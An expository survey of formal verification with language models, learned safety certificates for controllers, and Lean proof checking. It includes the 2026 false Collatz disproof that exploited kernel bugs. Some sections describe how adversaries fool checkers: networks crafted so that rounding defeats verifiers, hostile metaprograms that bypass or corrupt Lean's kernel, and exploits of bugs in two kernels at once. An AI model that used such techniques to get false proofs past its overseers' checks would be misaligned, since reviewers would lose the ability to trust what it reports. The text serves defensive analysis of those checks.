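Quokka's test set contains 866 problems from the software verification competition SV-COMP. The programs average 52 lines, compared with 18 to 25 in the sets used for earlier tools, and include multiple loops, functions, arrays and pointers. Wei and colleagues tested nine models, and the table gives results for the weakest, the strongest and one in between. "Extra" problems are those solved within the time limit that UAutomizer alone did not solve in the same time.

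| Model | Correct invariants | Extra at 60 s | Extra at 500 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 342 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 620 | 16 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 710 | 21 | 1 |

Stronger models have appeared since, so the counts are out of date as a measure of what models can do. The drop in the counts between the 60-second and 500-second limits is more informative. A useful invariant saves UAutomizer enough time to solve some problems within 60 seconds that it otherwise couldn't. Given 500 seconds, UAutomizer solves nearly all of those problems unaided, so they no longer count as extra.

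Wei and colleagues conclude that models struggle to provide useful invariants for the hardest problems. But they say they focused on problems UAutomizer can solve within the time budget, because they wanted to measure speed. That leaves few problems on which an invariant could make a difference at 500 seconds. Their results on harder problems are better. Of 47 programs that UAutomizer could not solve in ten minutes, Quokka with GPT-5.2 solved 24, and LEMUR, upgraded to the same model, solved 20. Of 50 problems they drew at random from those UAutomizer had failed to solve, LEMUR solved 12. So models contribute proofs that the base solver would not find in a reasonable time, as well as speeding up proofs it would find anyway.

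Best-of-N sampling, which draws N invariants from the model and keeps the one that leads to the fastest proof, also helped. With eight samples from GPT-5.2, the number of extra problems solved rose from 21 to 25 at 60 seconds, and from 1 to 3 at 500 seconds. Beyond eight, the parallel queries competed for memory and processor time, and the gains stopped. With a sound verifier, the only downside of more samples is the extra computation, but if a checker sometimes errs, each sample is another chance of a false acceptance.

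Fine-tuning gave a smaller improvement. Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on invariants that UAutomizer had produced for 3,589 synthetic programs, which raised its number of correct invariants from 419 to 431. *Not All Invariants Are Equal* (2026) attributes limited gains of this kind to the quality of the training data, since models may learn the peculiarities of a particular verifier instead of the logic of programs. King and Koutavas achieved a much larger improvement, though on a different task. They built training data by damaging correct invariants with 26 kinds of edit and keeping the ones that failed verification, together with the verifier's error message. After training, a small model, Gemma-4-E4B, verified 50.8% of 472 Dafny programs, up from 8.1%.

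The choice of base solver explains a good part of the earlier tools' results. On LaM4Inv's set of 316 programs, UAutomizer with no language model solved 299 in ten seconds. LaM4Inv had solved 144 by then and reached 299 only after ten minutes. On a set of 469 programs from Loopy, UAutomizer solved 413 in ten minutes and Loopy solved 403. A good conventional verifier could already solve many of the programs on which researchers demonstrated language models.

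### Feedback that a model can use

An ICE learner makes full use of every counterexample, because each later candidate has to fit it. Language models have been less reliable at this. Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025), in *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, tested models of the GPT-4o generation on 210 problems. With instructions and worked examples, the models generated correct invariants for at most 78% of the problems. But they repaired at most 16% of failed candidates when given the verifier's feedback. Reasoning models do better. In the experiments by Bharti and colleagues, o3-mini failed on 38 of the 133 programs at first and solved all 38 within three more attempts, using Z3's counterexamples.

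Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, think a counterexample is the wrong kind of feedback for a language model, because models usually have the right general idea and get a detail wrong. In one of their examples, a loop runs m times, with j counting from 1, and each pass adds 1 to a or subtracts 1 from it. The claim to prove is that a ends up between −m and m. GPT-4o correctly proposed that a lies between −(j − 1) and j − 1, but left out the upper limit j ≤ m + 1. When the researchers replied only that the invariants were insufficient, the model replaced its correct clause with the claim itself, which is not inductive.

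Their tool, LORIS, instead prompts the model to prove the condition that failed. In this case the proof contained the step "j = m + 1 when the loop ends". A second call to a language model translates each step into a logical implication, here (j > m) ⇒ (j = m + 1), and an SMT solver tests it. The implication is invalid because j could be larger, so LORIS reports that error to the model, which adds the missing limit. The translation is no more trustworthy than the proof, but a mistranslation can only produce misleading advice, because the verifier Frama-C still accepts or rejects the invariant.

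With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 programs in at least one of five runs, and 93.1% of all runs succeeded. LaM4Inv and Clause2Inv, using the same model, succeeded in about 85% of runs. LORIS used several times as many tokens.

*LimICE* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ICE scheme but requires less of each proposal. Its learner builds the invariant as a sequence of lemmas. Each lemma must hold at the start, and one pass of the loop must preserve it from every state that satisfies it and all the earlier lemmas. An earlier lemma can therefore support a later one, as the remainder clause supported "x is not 700" in Houdini. A new lemma must include every positive example and respect every implication, but it only has to exclude one negative example, not all of them. Once the teacher accepts a lemma, the learner can discard the negative examples that the lemma excludes and the implications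 whose first state it excludes, so the remaining lemmas have fewer constraints to satisfy.

LimICE builds its lemmas from comparisons supplied by a language model, and it switches to the older decision-tree learner when the search stalls. With DeepSeek V3.2, LimICE solved 349 of 367 linear problems and 47 of 50 nonlinear ones, while Clause2Inv solved 311 and 38 with the same model. With a 7-billion-parameter model in place of DeepSeek, LimICE still solved 326 of the linear problems, of which the decision-tree learner completed 39.

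VerIbmc, by Pirzada and colleagues, first generates candidate invariants without a language model. It uses the six comparison operators to relate each pair of variables, and each variable to each constant in the loop, and keeps the comparisons that the verifier ESBMC proves inductive. If these are not enough for a proof, a local language model proposes more, and VerIbmc checks the parts of each proposal separately. For example, suppose a program starts with x = 1 and y unknown, and while x ≤ 10 it sets y to 10 − x and then adds 1 to x. The goal is to prove that y < 10 when the loop ends. A model might propose "y = 0, and either x = 1 or x + y = 11". ESBMC refutes the first part and proves the second. When the loop ends, x is at least 11, so y = 11 − x is at most 0, which is less than 10.

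Pirzada and colleagues also tried putting ESBMC's counterexamples into the prompt, but this did not improve results and often made them worse, especially with smaller models. Results were better when the prompt listed which comparisons the verifier had proved, refuted or left undecided.

The best configuration, with the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, solved 431 of 499 problems. Without the symbolic phase and the checking of separate parts, it solved 428. For Llama-3.1-8B, these steps added 35 problems. The smaller gain for the larger model fits the prediction by Wei and colleagues that elaborate repair becomes unnecessary as models improve. However, the LimICE results suggest that a strong model can still benefit from help when the task requires long combinations of conditions. DeepSeek V3.2 solved only 195 of the linear problems when it had to produce complete invariants, and 322 when LimICE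 assembled them from the model's comparisons.

### What an acceptance guarantees

These systems use checkers of very different strength, sometimes within one tool.

| Check | Where it appears | What passing it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Observation of test runs | Daikon, as used by Pei and colleagues | The property held in those runs |
| Bounded model checking | LaM4Inv's filter | No violation within a fixed number of passes |
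| Proof of the invariant conditions | Loopy, LORIS, Clause2Inv, LimICE, VerIbmc, LaM4Inv's final check | The claim holds after any number of passes |
| Two queries to a sound verifier | Quokka | The same, and a refutation is also reliable |

A bounded model checker unrolls the loop k times and searches for a violation. For the x-plus-7 loop with k = 99, it finds no violation of "x is below 700", because x has reached only 696. With k = 100, it finds one. This weakness is tolerable in LaM4Inv because the bounded check only selects material for a candidate, which must still pass a full proof. If the bounded check gave the final verdict, a proposer could get any false statement accepted as long as its first violation came after iteration k.

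VerIbmc's verifier began as a bounded model checker, but VerIbmc uses it with k-induction, which also requires a proof that whenever a property holds in k successive states, it holds in the next one. The k states need not be reachable, so the proof of "x is not 700" still fails, however large k is. A sequence of k values ending in 686, 693 satisfies the property throughout, but the next value is 700. The proof succeeds only with a stronger invariant, which the language model has to supply.

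A tool can combine sound individual checks wrongly. Frama-C tests each condition separately and assumes the proposed invariants while testing the final claim, whether or not it has proved them. It can therefore report the final claim as "valid" because it assumed a false invariant. LORIS accepts only when every condition has passed. Bharti and colleagues print a code fragment that asserts the negations of all three conditions and calls the solver once. Taken literally, this is the joint query that would accept "x is below 700". But their text describes three separate checks, and in their worked example Z3 rejected a candidate that failed only the third condition, which the joint query would have accepted. The mistake therefore seems to be in the printed fragment, not in the tool they ran.

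These studies come closest to accepting a wrong invariant in their handling of integer overflow. Pirzada and colleagues excluded 21 of their original 520 programs because overflow was unavoidable with the fixed-width integers of a real machine. Up to 14 of the programs they count as solved passed only when ESBMC treated integers as unbounded. Those proofs are valid for an idealised program but may be false of the compiled one, as with the x-plus-7 loop on a 32-bit machine. The paper is inconsistent about how widely unbounded integers were used. They are presented as an exception in the account of the experiments but as the rule in the discussion of limitations, which adds that the evaluation did not check for overflow. According to Pirzada and colleagues, the competing tools all assume unbounded integers. They suggest checking every accepted invariant again with exact machine arithmetic,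 which would not require the language model to do anything differently.

Other errors lie outside the invariant. Fan and colleagues found systematic mistakes in existing benchmark sets and corrected them before running their experiments. Wei and colleagues examined 50 Quokka timeouts by hand. In 6 of them, the model's invariant was correct and the claim in the benchmark was false. Fan and colleagues also list the SMT solver as a threat to their results, because researchers have found soundness bugs in such solvers. Such a bug would be an implementation gap in every tool that relied on that solver.

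## Learned safety certificates for controllers and neural networks

A loop invariant describes a set of states that a program cannot leave. Control engineers need the same thing for physical systems, such as a drone that must stay clear of a wall. The state x of such a system is a list of real numbers, such as positions and speeds. It changes continuously according to the equation dx/dt = f(x), where f(x) is the rate of change in state x, including the effect of the controller. Simulations cover only some of the infinitely many starting states, so here too a guarantee requires a proof, which relies on a certificate.

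### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

A barrier certificate assigns a number B(x) to every state x. In the form that Cao, Song and colleagues use in *LLM2Cert* (2026), it has to meet three conditions:

1. B(x) ≥ 0 in every starting state.
2. ∇B(x) · f(x) > 0 in every state where B(x) = 0.
3. B(x) < 0 in every unsafe state.

The expression in the second condition is the rate at which B changes as the system moves. The conditions match the three for a loop invariant, which here is the set of states where B(x) ≥ 0. To leave this set, the system would have to pass through a state where B is 0 and falling, but the second condition requires B to be rising wherever it is 0.

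The system dx/dt = x³ − x has one variable. Between −1 and 1 the state moves toward 0, and outside that range it moves away from 0 without bound. The system starts between −0.5 and 0.5 and is unsafe once x reaches 1.5 or −1.5. The candidate B(x) = 1.44 − x² is positive in every starting state and negative in every unsafe one. But at x = 1.2, where B is 0, x grows at a rate of 0.528, so B falls and the check fails. The system never reaches 1.2 or −1.2 from its starting states, so B is positive in every reachable state, and the candidate fails only because it is not inductive, like "x is not 700" in the program example. The candidate B(x) = 0.64 − x² passes. At x = 0.8 the state moves back toward 0 at a rate of 0.288, so B rises at about 0.46, and the same holds at −0.8.

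A Lyapunov function V proves something further, that the system settles at an equilibrium, a state in which f is zero. With the equilibrium at 0, the conditions are

V(0) = 0, and for every other x, V(x) > 0 and ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0.

V works like the energy of a pendulum that loses speed to friction. In the example, V(x) = x² changes at the rate 2x²(x² − 1), which is negative everywhere between −1 and 1 except at 0, so every trajectory that starts in that range approaches 0. Engineers call such a range a region of attraction and want it to be as large as possible. For any c below 1, the states with V(x) ≤ c also form an invariant.

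### Training a network to be the certificate

For decades engineers designed these functions by hand or searched for them among polynomials. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, trained a neural network to be the Lyapunov function, together with the controller. Their learner draws sample states and adjusts both by gradient descent to reduce

average over the samples of [max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, ∇V(x) · f(x))] + V(0)².

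This score is zero if none of the samples violates a condition, but a condition may still fail at states between them. The solver dReal therefore searches the whole domain for a violation. If it finds one, the state joins the training set and training resumes. If it proves there is none, the procedure accepts the certificate. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) still describes this cycle of training and verification as a standard way to obtain neural certificates.

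The loop resembles ICE, but its learner has access to f and can compute which condition a state violates, so the counterexamples need no labels. The loop also lacks ICE's guarantee of convergence, because gradient descent may fail to fit a counterexample already in the training set.

Chang and colleagues tested four systems with two to six state variables, among them a balancing robot and a hovering aircraft. In each case the solver took less than a tenth as long as the learning. The regions of attraction were several times larger than those of a standard linear controller. The solver also checked certificates from sum-of-squares optimisation, the usual technique for polynomials, and they passed in only one of the four examples.

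Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2023), in *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems*, extend the loop to systems with random disturbances, such as gusts of wind. A proof of absolute safety may then be impossible, so the aim is safety with at least some probability p. The certificate is a function V that is never negative and meets three further conditions:

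- V(x) ≤ 1 in every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- The expected value of V after one step is no larger than V now, wherever V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p).

For p = 0.99, V is at most 1 at the start and at least 100 in every unsafe state. A gambler who starts with 1 coin and plays games that are fair or worse has at most a 1% chance of ever holding 100. The same bound applies to V, so the system has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. If V must also fall by a fixed amount on average until the system reaches a target, the certificate proves that the system reaches the target safely with probability at least 99%.

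A solver cannot check the condition on expected values directly because nobody has a general formula for the expected output of a neural network. The verifier instead places a grid over the state space and checks a stricter condition at the grid points. If neighbouring points are a distance τ apart, V must fall on average by more than τ · K, where

K = L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1)

and L_V, L_f and L_π limit how fast the certificate, the system's dynamics and the controller can change from one state to the next. If all three limits are 2, then K is 14, and a grid with spacing 0.01 requires an average fall of more than 0.14. This margin covers the states between the grid points. The learner is therefore trained to keep L_V and L_π small, since a smoother network passes on a coarser grid. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid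 Guarantees*, tested the method on three tasks.

### How large a system the checkers can handle

A grid with 100 points along each variable has 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six. Other methods of checking also become much slower as variables are added. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) write in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* that checking is the main bottleneck in learning barrier functions, and that the computation it requires depends on both the size of the network and the number of state variables. They replaced the SMT solver with bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, limits on the network's output that hold for every state in a box. If the limits are too loose to settle the question, the verifier can split the box and compute limits for each part.

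Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, adapted α,β-CROWN, a leading tool of this kind, to Lyapunov functions. On systems with two variables it took about 4 seconds, where dReal took between two minutes and eleven hours. Larger systems were much harder:

| System | State variables | What the check established | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
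| Pendulum and similar | 2 | Region of attraction | 3 to 4 seconds |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | Region of attraction | 21 hours |
| Quadrotor moving in a plane | 6 | The system cannot leave a certain set | 58 hours |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | No proof | – |

For the last system, more than a million simulated flights all reached the target. But a longer search often still found states that violated the Lyapunov conditions, so the function trained alongside the controller was not a valid certificate, though the controller itself may well be good.

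A proposer can make the checker's work easier. Shi, Hsieh and Zhang (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train the network directly on the bounds that a verifier computes, and split difficult boxes during training. On their largest system, a planar quadrotor, this cut verification time by a factor of more than 11 and gave a region of attraction 164 times larger than the one from the counterexample-guided method. Training against a sound checker's calculations is harmless, but if the calculations had a flaw, the same training could produce a network that passes because of it.

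*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports much faster verification on graphics processors for six systems, but acknowledges that the computation required still grows rapidly with the number of state variables and can eventually make verification intractable.

### What an accepted certificate depends on

dReal works to a numerical tolerance, δ. It either establishes that a query has no solution or finds a solution to a slightly loosened version of the query. The tolerance can therefore cause a false alarm, which merely adds a training example, but it cannot cause a false acceptance.

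A tolerance that loosens the conditions on the certificate is more dangerous. In the one-variable system, B(x) = 1.0004 − x² falls at a rate of 0.0008 at the boundary of the supposedly safe set, so a checker that ignored violations smaller than 0.001 would accept it. But that set includes x = 1.0001, and from there the system reaches the unsafe value 1.5 in about four units of time.

Chang and colleagues loosened their conditions by excluding a small ball around the equilibrium, where V and its rate of change are both close to zero and rounding causes trouble. For the aircraft and the balancing robot, they also relaxed the conditions slightly after training converged, to avoid numerical problems in dReal. Li, Zhong and colleagues later identified a more basic error in the 2019 method. They judged its convergence guarantee unsound because the method did not ensure that the controller held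 the system still at the intended equilibrium, so the system might not settle there. This error can go undetected because the solver checks only states outside the ball. For example, if dx/dt = 0.05 − x and V(x) = x², then V falls everywhere outside a ball of radius 0.1 around 0, but the system settles at 0.05.

Li, Zhong and colleagues build the equilibrium into the controller's formula. Their check still excludes a region near the equilibrium, so they prove only that the system enters a chosen set of the form V(x) ≤ c and then stays inside. This is a weaker claim than convergence to the equilibrium.

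To measure how much such tolerances matter, Cao and colleagues ran five existing tools on 51 systems. For 19 of them, at least one tool produced a certificate that met the tool's own conditions. Only 11 of the 19 certificates passed when the conditions had to hold exactly. The other eight remain unproven but are not necessarily all wrong, since dReal gave an inconclusive answer for four of them.

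LLM2Cert uses a language model to propose a formula for the certificate and, where needed, a controller. It sends each condition to an SMT solver or to the proof assistant Lean. In one example, the safe set is a disc of radius 1, and the condition at its edge involves a cosine. The cosine ruled out most of the solvers, and the remaining one ran out of time. The language model then wrote a Lean proof, which succeeded on the third attempt. The model could write the proof but not change the statement, and an audit rejected any proof with placeholders or extra axioms.

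LLM2Cert certified 81 of 105 systems, with a limit of 40 minutes per system. Solvers alone could confirm 59 of the 81 certificates. The other 22 needed Lean, and all of them involved non-polynomial functions. The benchmark includes 25 systems with five or more variables, so a short formula can sometimes succeed at sizes where neural certificates take a great deal of computation to check.

An exact proof applies only to the model's equations, and Chatterjee and colleagues note that most models of physical systems are imperfect approximations inferred from data. If the one-variable system actually follows dx/dt = x³ − 0.6x, then at x = 0.8 it moves outward at a rate of 0.032, and the barrier that passed the check is no longer valid. Adding random disturbances to the model allows for some of this error, but someone has to choose their distribution too. One standard set of test problems for verifiers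 replaces the equations of a quadrotor with a small neural network trained to imitate them, so a proof applies to the network. This mismatch between model and system is a specification gap, and it is much larger for proposals to prove advanced AI systems safe, which need a faithful model of the world.

### Networks built to mislead a verifier

The proofs also treat a neural network's numbers as exact real numbers, but computers round after almost every operation, so even the order of operations can change the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give slightly different results. The same network can therefore produce different outputs on different hardware, and none of them may exactly match the output that the verifier analysed.

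Most research on this problem concerns image classifiers. A classifier is robust at an image if every image within a small distance of it receives the same label. A verifier tries to prove this for all of the infinitely many images in that range. In an ordinarily trained network, rounding usually matters only when two labels have almost equal scores, but an adversary who designs the network can make rounding matter much more.

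Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, consider someone who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted source. An attacker could design the network so that the verifier fails to detect its unsafe behaviour. Jia and Rinard show that rounding errors can invalidate the guarantees of MIPVerify, a complete verifier, which in theory settles every case. By changing the network itself, they could also induce wrong results from CROWN, a verifier that computes conservative bounds and sometimes reaches no conclusion.

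Zombori and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built networks that were not robust but that a complete verifier certified as robust. The verifier's mathematical guarantee depended on exact arithmetic in both the network and the verifier, but neither used it.

One repair is for the verifier to round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that its own rounding errors can only make its results more conservative. This handles errors in the verifier but not differences between the exact network and the deployed one. An adversary can design a network that behaves well in exact arithmetic and changes its answers only in a particular hardware or software environment. A verifier that analyses the exact network will correctly certify it, but the certificate will not cover the deployed network. Jia and Rinard therefore call for verification that models the arithmetic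 of both the verifier and the deployed program. The result then applies only to that implementation, and a change of hardware or software may require a new check.

### Testing the verifiers

Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs, and false acceptances are hard to notice. If a tool reports that a network is robust and nobody can find a counterexample, the report may be correct or the counterexample may be hard to find. In the 2023 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, a tool called Marabou scored 100% on a set of vision transformer problems. No competitor had found a counterexample to any of them. The result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

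In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested verifiers on problems with known answers. They trained 26 networks to give wrong answers at planted counterexamples that are hard to find with the usual automated searches. They also included problems without planted counterexamples, so that developers could not assume that every claim was false. A verifier must have a bug if it certifies a network on a region containing one of the 206 planted counterexamples. The test exposed bugs in three established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

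The 2026 competition included a version of this test. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) also describes a change to the tolerance rules. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the problem's limits by a small amount, so one tool could prove a property, another could offer a counterexample just outside the permitted range, and both could count as correct. The organisers now require the input to satisfy the limits exactly. If the output misses its limit by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets credit, but its answer cannot count as evidence against another tool's proof. The organisers acknowledge that their reference calculation also uses rounded arithmetic, so the closest cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

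Under the rules, a tool that claims a violation must supply a counterexample that the organisers can run, but a claimed proof stands unless someone refutes it. One entrant, SobolBox, reports a property as proved when its search of sampled inputs finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers recorded only two wrong or unsupported results among its hundreds of answers, but SobolBox did not enter the SoundnessBench problems, which are designed to defeat this kind of search.

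α,β-CROWN won, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Second place went to Vibecheck, which solved 3,108. Its developers had created it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It does not appear in the list of tools with wrong or unsupported results, which is good evidence that it works on problems like these. But in this case AI wrote the checker itself, and users have to trust that code whenever it reports a proof.

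Ladner and colleagues' longer-term goal is to require verifiers to supply a proof whenever they claim that no violation exists. A small separate program could then check each answer, as with certifying algorithms, which would remove much of the need for this trust. Some verifiers already produce such proofs, but Zhou and colleagues point out that the method is tied to a specific verifier and cannot test most of the others.

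## The false Collatz disproof accepted by the Lean kernel

Unlike most neural network verifiers, many proof assistants produce proofs that a separate program can check. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. AI systems now write Lean proofs that are far too long for people to read. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and was 500,000 lines long. In 2026, Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and was 13 million lines long. Confidence in such a proof depends heavily on Lean's kernel, which in July 2026 accepted a bogus proof that the Collatz conjecture is false.

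### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean user writes definitions, statements and proofs as source text. Many proofs consist of tactics, which are commands such as "simplify" or "use induction" that work out the detailed steps. Lean's elaborator runs the tactics, fills in whatever the text leaves implicit, and produces a proof term, which is a complete expression in Lean's logic. This logic treats a statement as a type, like "integer" in a programming language, and a proof as an expression of that type. The kernel computes the proof term's type and accepts the proof if that type matches the statement.

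The elaborator is untrusted. It is large, and users can extend it with their own programs, which is called metaprogramming. Lean defines False as a statement with no proof, and every other statement follows from it. The kernel must therefore never accept a proof of False, so bug hunters try to construct one that it accepts.

Metaprograms create a further risk because they run while Lean processes the file. They can read and write files on the user's computer, and they normally run in the same process as the kernel and share its memory. A hostile metaprogram can add a theorem that the kernel never checked or corrupt the kernel's memory. Even a flawless kernel would not prevent this, so anyone who does not trust a proof's author has to check the proof in a process that does not run the author's code. Rocq (formerly Coq) has the same weakness. A reply in the forum thread *How can Coq accept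 an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?* explains that buggy tactics are harmless as long as they do not corrupt memory, but that users can corrupt it.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. It then describes four checks of increasing strength:

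| Check | What it adds | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Blue check marks in the editor | The kernel accepted a proof of this statement | Unfinished proofs or extra axioms elsewhere in the project |
| List of axioms used | Reveals unfinished proofs and added axioms | Code that bypasses the kernel |
| lean4checker | Runs the stored proofs through the kernel again | Specially crafted files, code that changes what the statement means |
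| Comparator with a second kernel | Isolates the author's code and compares the statement with a trusted copy | Flaws in both kernels, an escape from the sandbox, a wrong trusted statement |

The current edition of The Lean Language Reference recommends always using Comparator if a proof might be malicious. For this check, a trusted person writes a challenge file that contains the statement without a proof, and the proposer supplies a solution file with the same statement and a proof. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package index, describes what happens next:

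1. Comparator builds both files inside a sandbox, which limits what their code can change on the computer.
2. It exports the resulting definitions and proof terms as plain data.
3. It confirms that every definition behind the challenge statement is identical in the solution, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
4. It passes the exported proof to Lean's kernel and, if the user wishes, to nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

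Comparator avoids loading Lean's compiled files, because that would put data chosen by an attacker directly into its memory. The user must also not have compiled the solution beforehand, since the solution's code could have altered the challenge file.

Lean's developers fixed two kernel bugs within a week that July, and only the second threatened Comparator. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the release note of July 22, exploiting it required hostile code in the kernel's own process, so Comparator was unaffected. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), dated July 28, warns that an attacker could exploit the second bug, the one behind the Collatz disproof, even through Comparator. A sandbox cannot stop this attack because the exported proof itself causes the kernel to misjudge it.

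### Two bugs and one proof

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1. Extensive computer searches have found no exception.

On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. It contained none of the placeholders Lean uses for missing steps. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the bug, and Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later (De Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

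The bug was in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types. A user defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its values, as when a natural number is defined as either zero or the successor of another natural number. The definition is nested if the new type appears inside another type, as in a tree whose nodes each hold a list of smaller trees. To process a nested definition, the kernel generates a simpler auxiliary one. Some parts of the original could drop out in this step without the kernel ever checking their types, so a definition could contain an expression that Lean's rules forbid. De Moura stresses that the rules themselves were sound, so the bug was in the implementation.

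Nanoda did check those parts, but it had a different bug. When an expression extracted one field from a record, nanoda did not verify the name of the record's type. Jeremy Chen had reported this, and the fix came a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar's proof also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, because the older nanoda wrongly accepted the expression that the official kernel did not check.

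Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that the two discoveries came so close together because models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available.

The elaborator would have caught the forbidden expression, but a metaprogram can bypass it and send a definition directly to the kernel. Some people therefore proposed restricting metaprogramming. De Moura calls this misguided, because soundness would then depend on an untrusted component not building a bad term. An attacker could also write the compiled files without using the elaborator, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself.

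Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to help search the kernel for more bugs. It found several other programming mistakes, again reachable only through metaprogramming. Nanoda caught all of them. Lean's developers fixed them in the official kernel, tightened its internal checks, and set the public Comparator website to run an up-to-date nanoda by default. De Moura published a second postmortem, about the bug hunt, on August 24.

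The June 2026 edition of The Lean Language Reference listed the assumptions behind a Comparator check, including that no implementation bug affects all the checkers simultaneously. Read literally, that assumption held in July, since each bug affected only one of the two checkers. Reservoir states a stricter requirement, that "Lean's kernel or nanoda is correct". Both had bugs, so this requirement was not met and the Collatz proof could pass.

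### How much a second kernel helps

In March 2026, Stérin ran an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 searched for proofs of False in several checkers. It found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda and none in the official Lean kernel. The failure to find one in Lean turned out to be weak evidence that its kernel was sound, since AI-assisted searches had found several bugs there by early August. A failed search mostly reflects the searcher's ability, and stronger models appeared within months. The experiment also doesn't suggest that nanoda was more reliable than the official kernel, but a second kernel is still useful if its mistakes differ from the first's.

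Suppose each of two kernels wrongly accepts one flawed proof in a thousand. If their errors are independent, both accept only one in a million. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption on programs that different people had written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. If two kernels share most of their weak spots, the chance that both accept a flawed proof may be close to one in a thousand.

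Copied code makes shared mistakes even more likely. Lean4lean, a kernel that Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean, had the same nested-type bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types is a port of the official code. Running lean4lean as a second check would not have caught Kumar's proof. Nanoda did not share the nested-type bug or any of the mistakes that OpenAI's system found.

But even complete independence would not justify the figure of one in a million against an adversary, because an adversary does not submit flawed proofs at random. If it takes 100 hours to find a bug in one kernel and 200 hours to find one in the other, an attacker needs about 300 hours, plus the time to combine them in one proof, so the second kernel adds to the attacker's work rather than multiplying it. The attack also works only while both bugs are unpatched, which is why the release note urges users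 to update nanoda as well as Lean. And if an exploit works on only one kernel, the disagreement reveals the bug.

### Paulson's objection

On July 30, Paulson, who originally developed Isabelle, drew a different lesson from the Collatz case. He thinks the kernels of Lean and Rocq contain too much. Isabelle's developers derive recursive data types and recursive functions from a few basic principles. These derivations are laborious but take place outside the kernel, so a mistake in them cannot lead to a contradiction. Lean and Rocq build these features into their kernels. The Lean bug involved nested inductive types, and several bugs in Rocq involved pattern matching in recursive functions.

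The history of Lean supports this diagnosis. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) writes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel throughout its release history. Lean 4 kept the kernel but added features for speed, including arithmetic on large numbers, nested inductive types and built-in projections, which extract fields from records. Soundness bugs appeared with these features. Kumar's proof exploited faulty handling of nested types in one kernel and of projections in the other, both of which are on Carneiro's list.

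A small kernel can still be unsound, as the early flaw in HOL's rules for definitions showed. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. He is unsure why systems like Lean do not derive these features from something simpler, but suspects a technical reason. Lean's developers are now taking some steps in this direction. Arthur Adjedj is renovating the official kernel and working on simpler ones, and Breitner has begun a project to translate inductive types into more basic forms.

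Paulson also objects that independent checking brings back the memory use that LCF avoided. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compares independent checking to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find when the first car breaks down that the spare does not work either.

Two days later, de Moura's postmortem reported several such errors. Nanoda rejected exploits of every kernel mistake that OpenAI's system had found, and an up-to-date copy would have rejected the Collatz proof too. So independent checkers have now rejected false proofs that the kernel accepted. But in all these cases people were already looking for bugs, and nobody learned of the bugs from Nanoda. Paulson's statement may still be accurate if "detected" means that a checker exposed a false proof that people would otherwise have believed.

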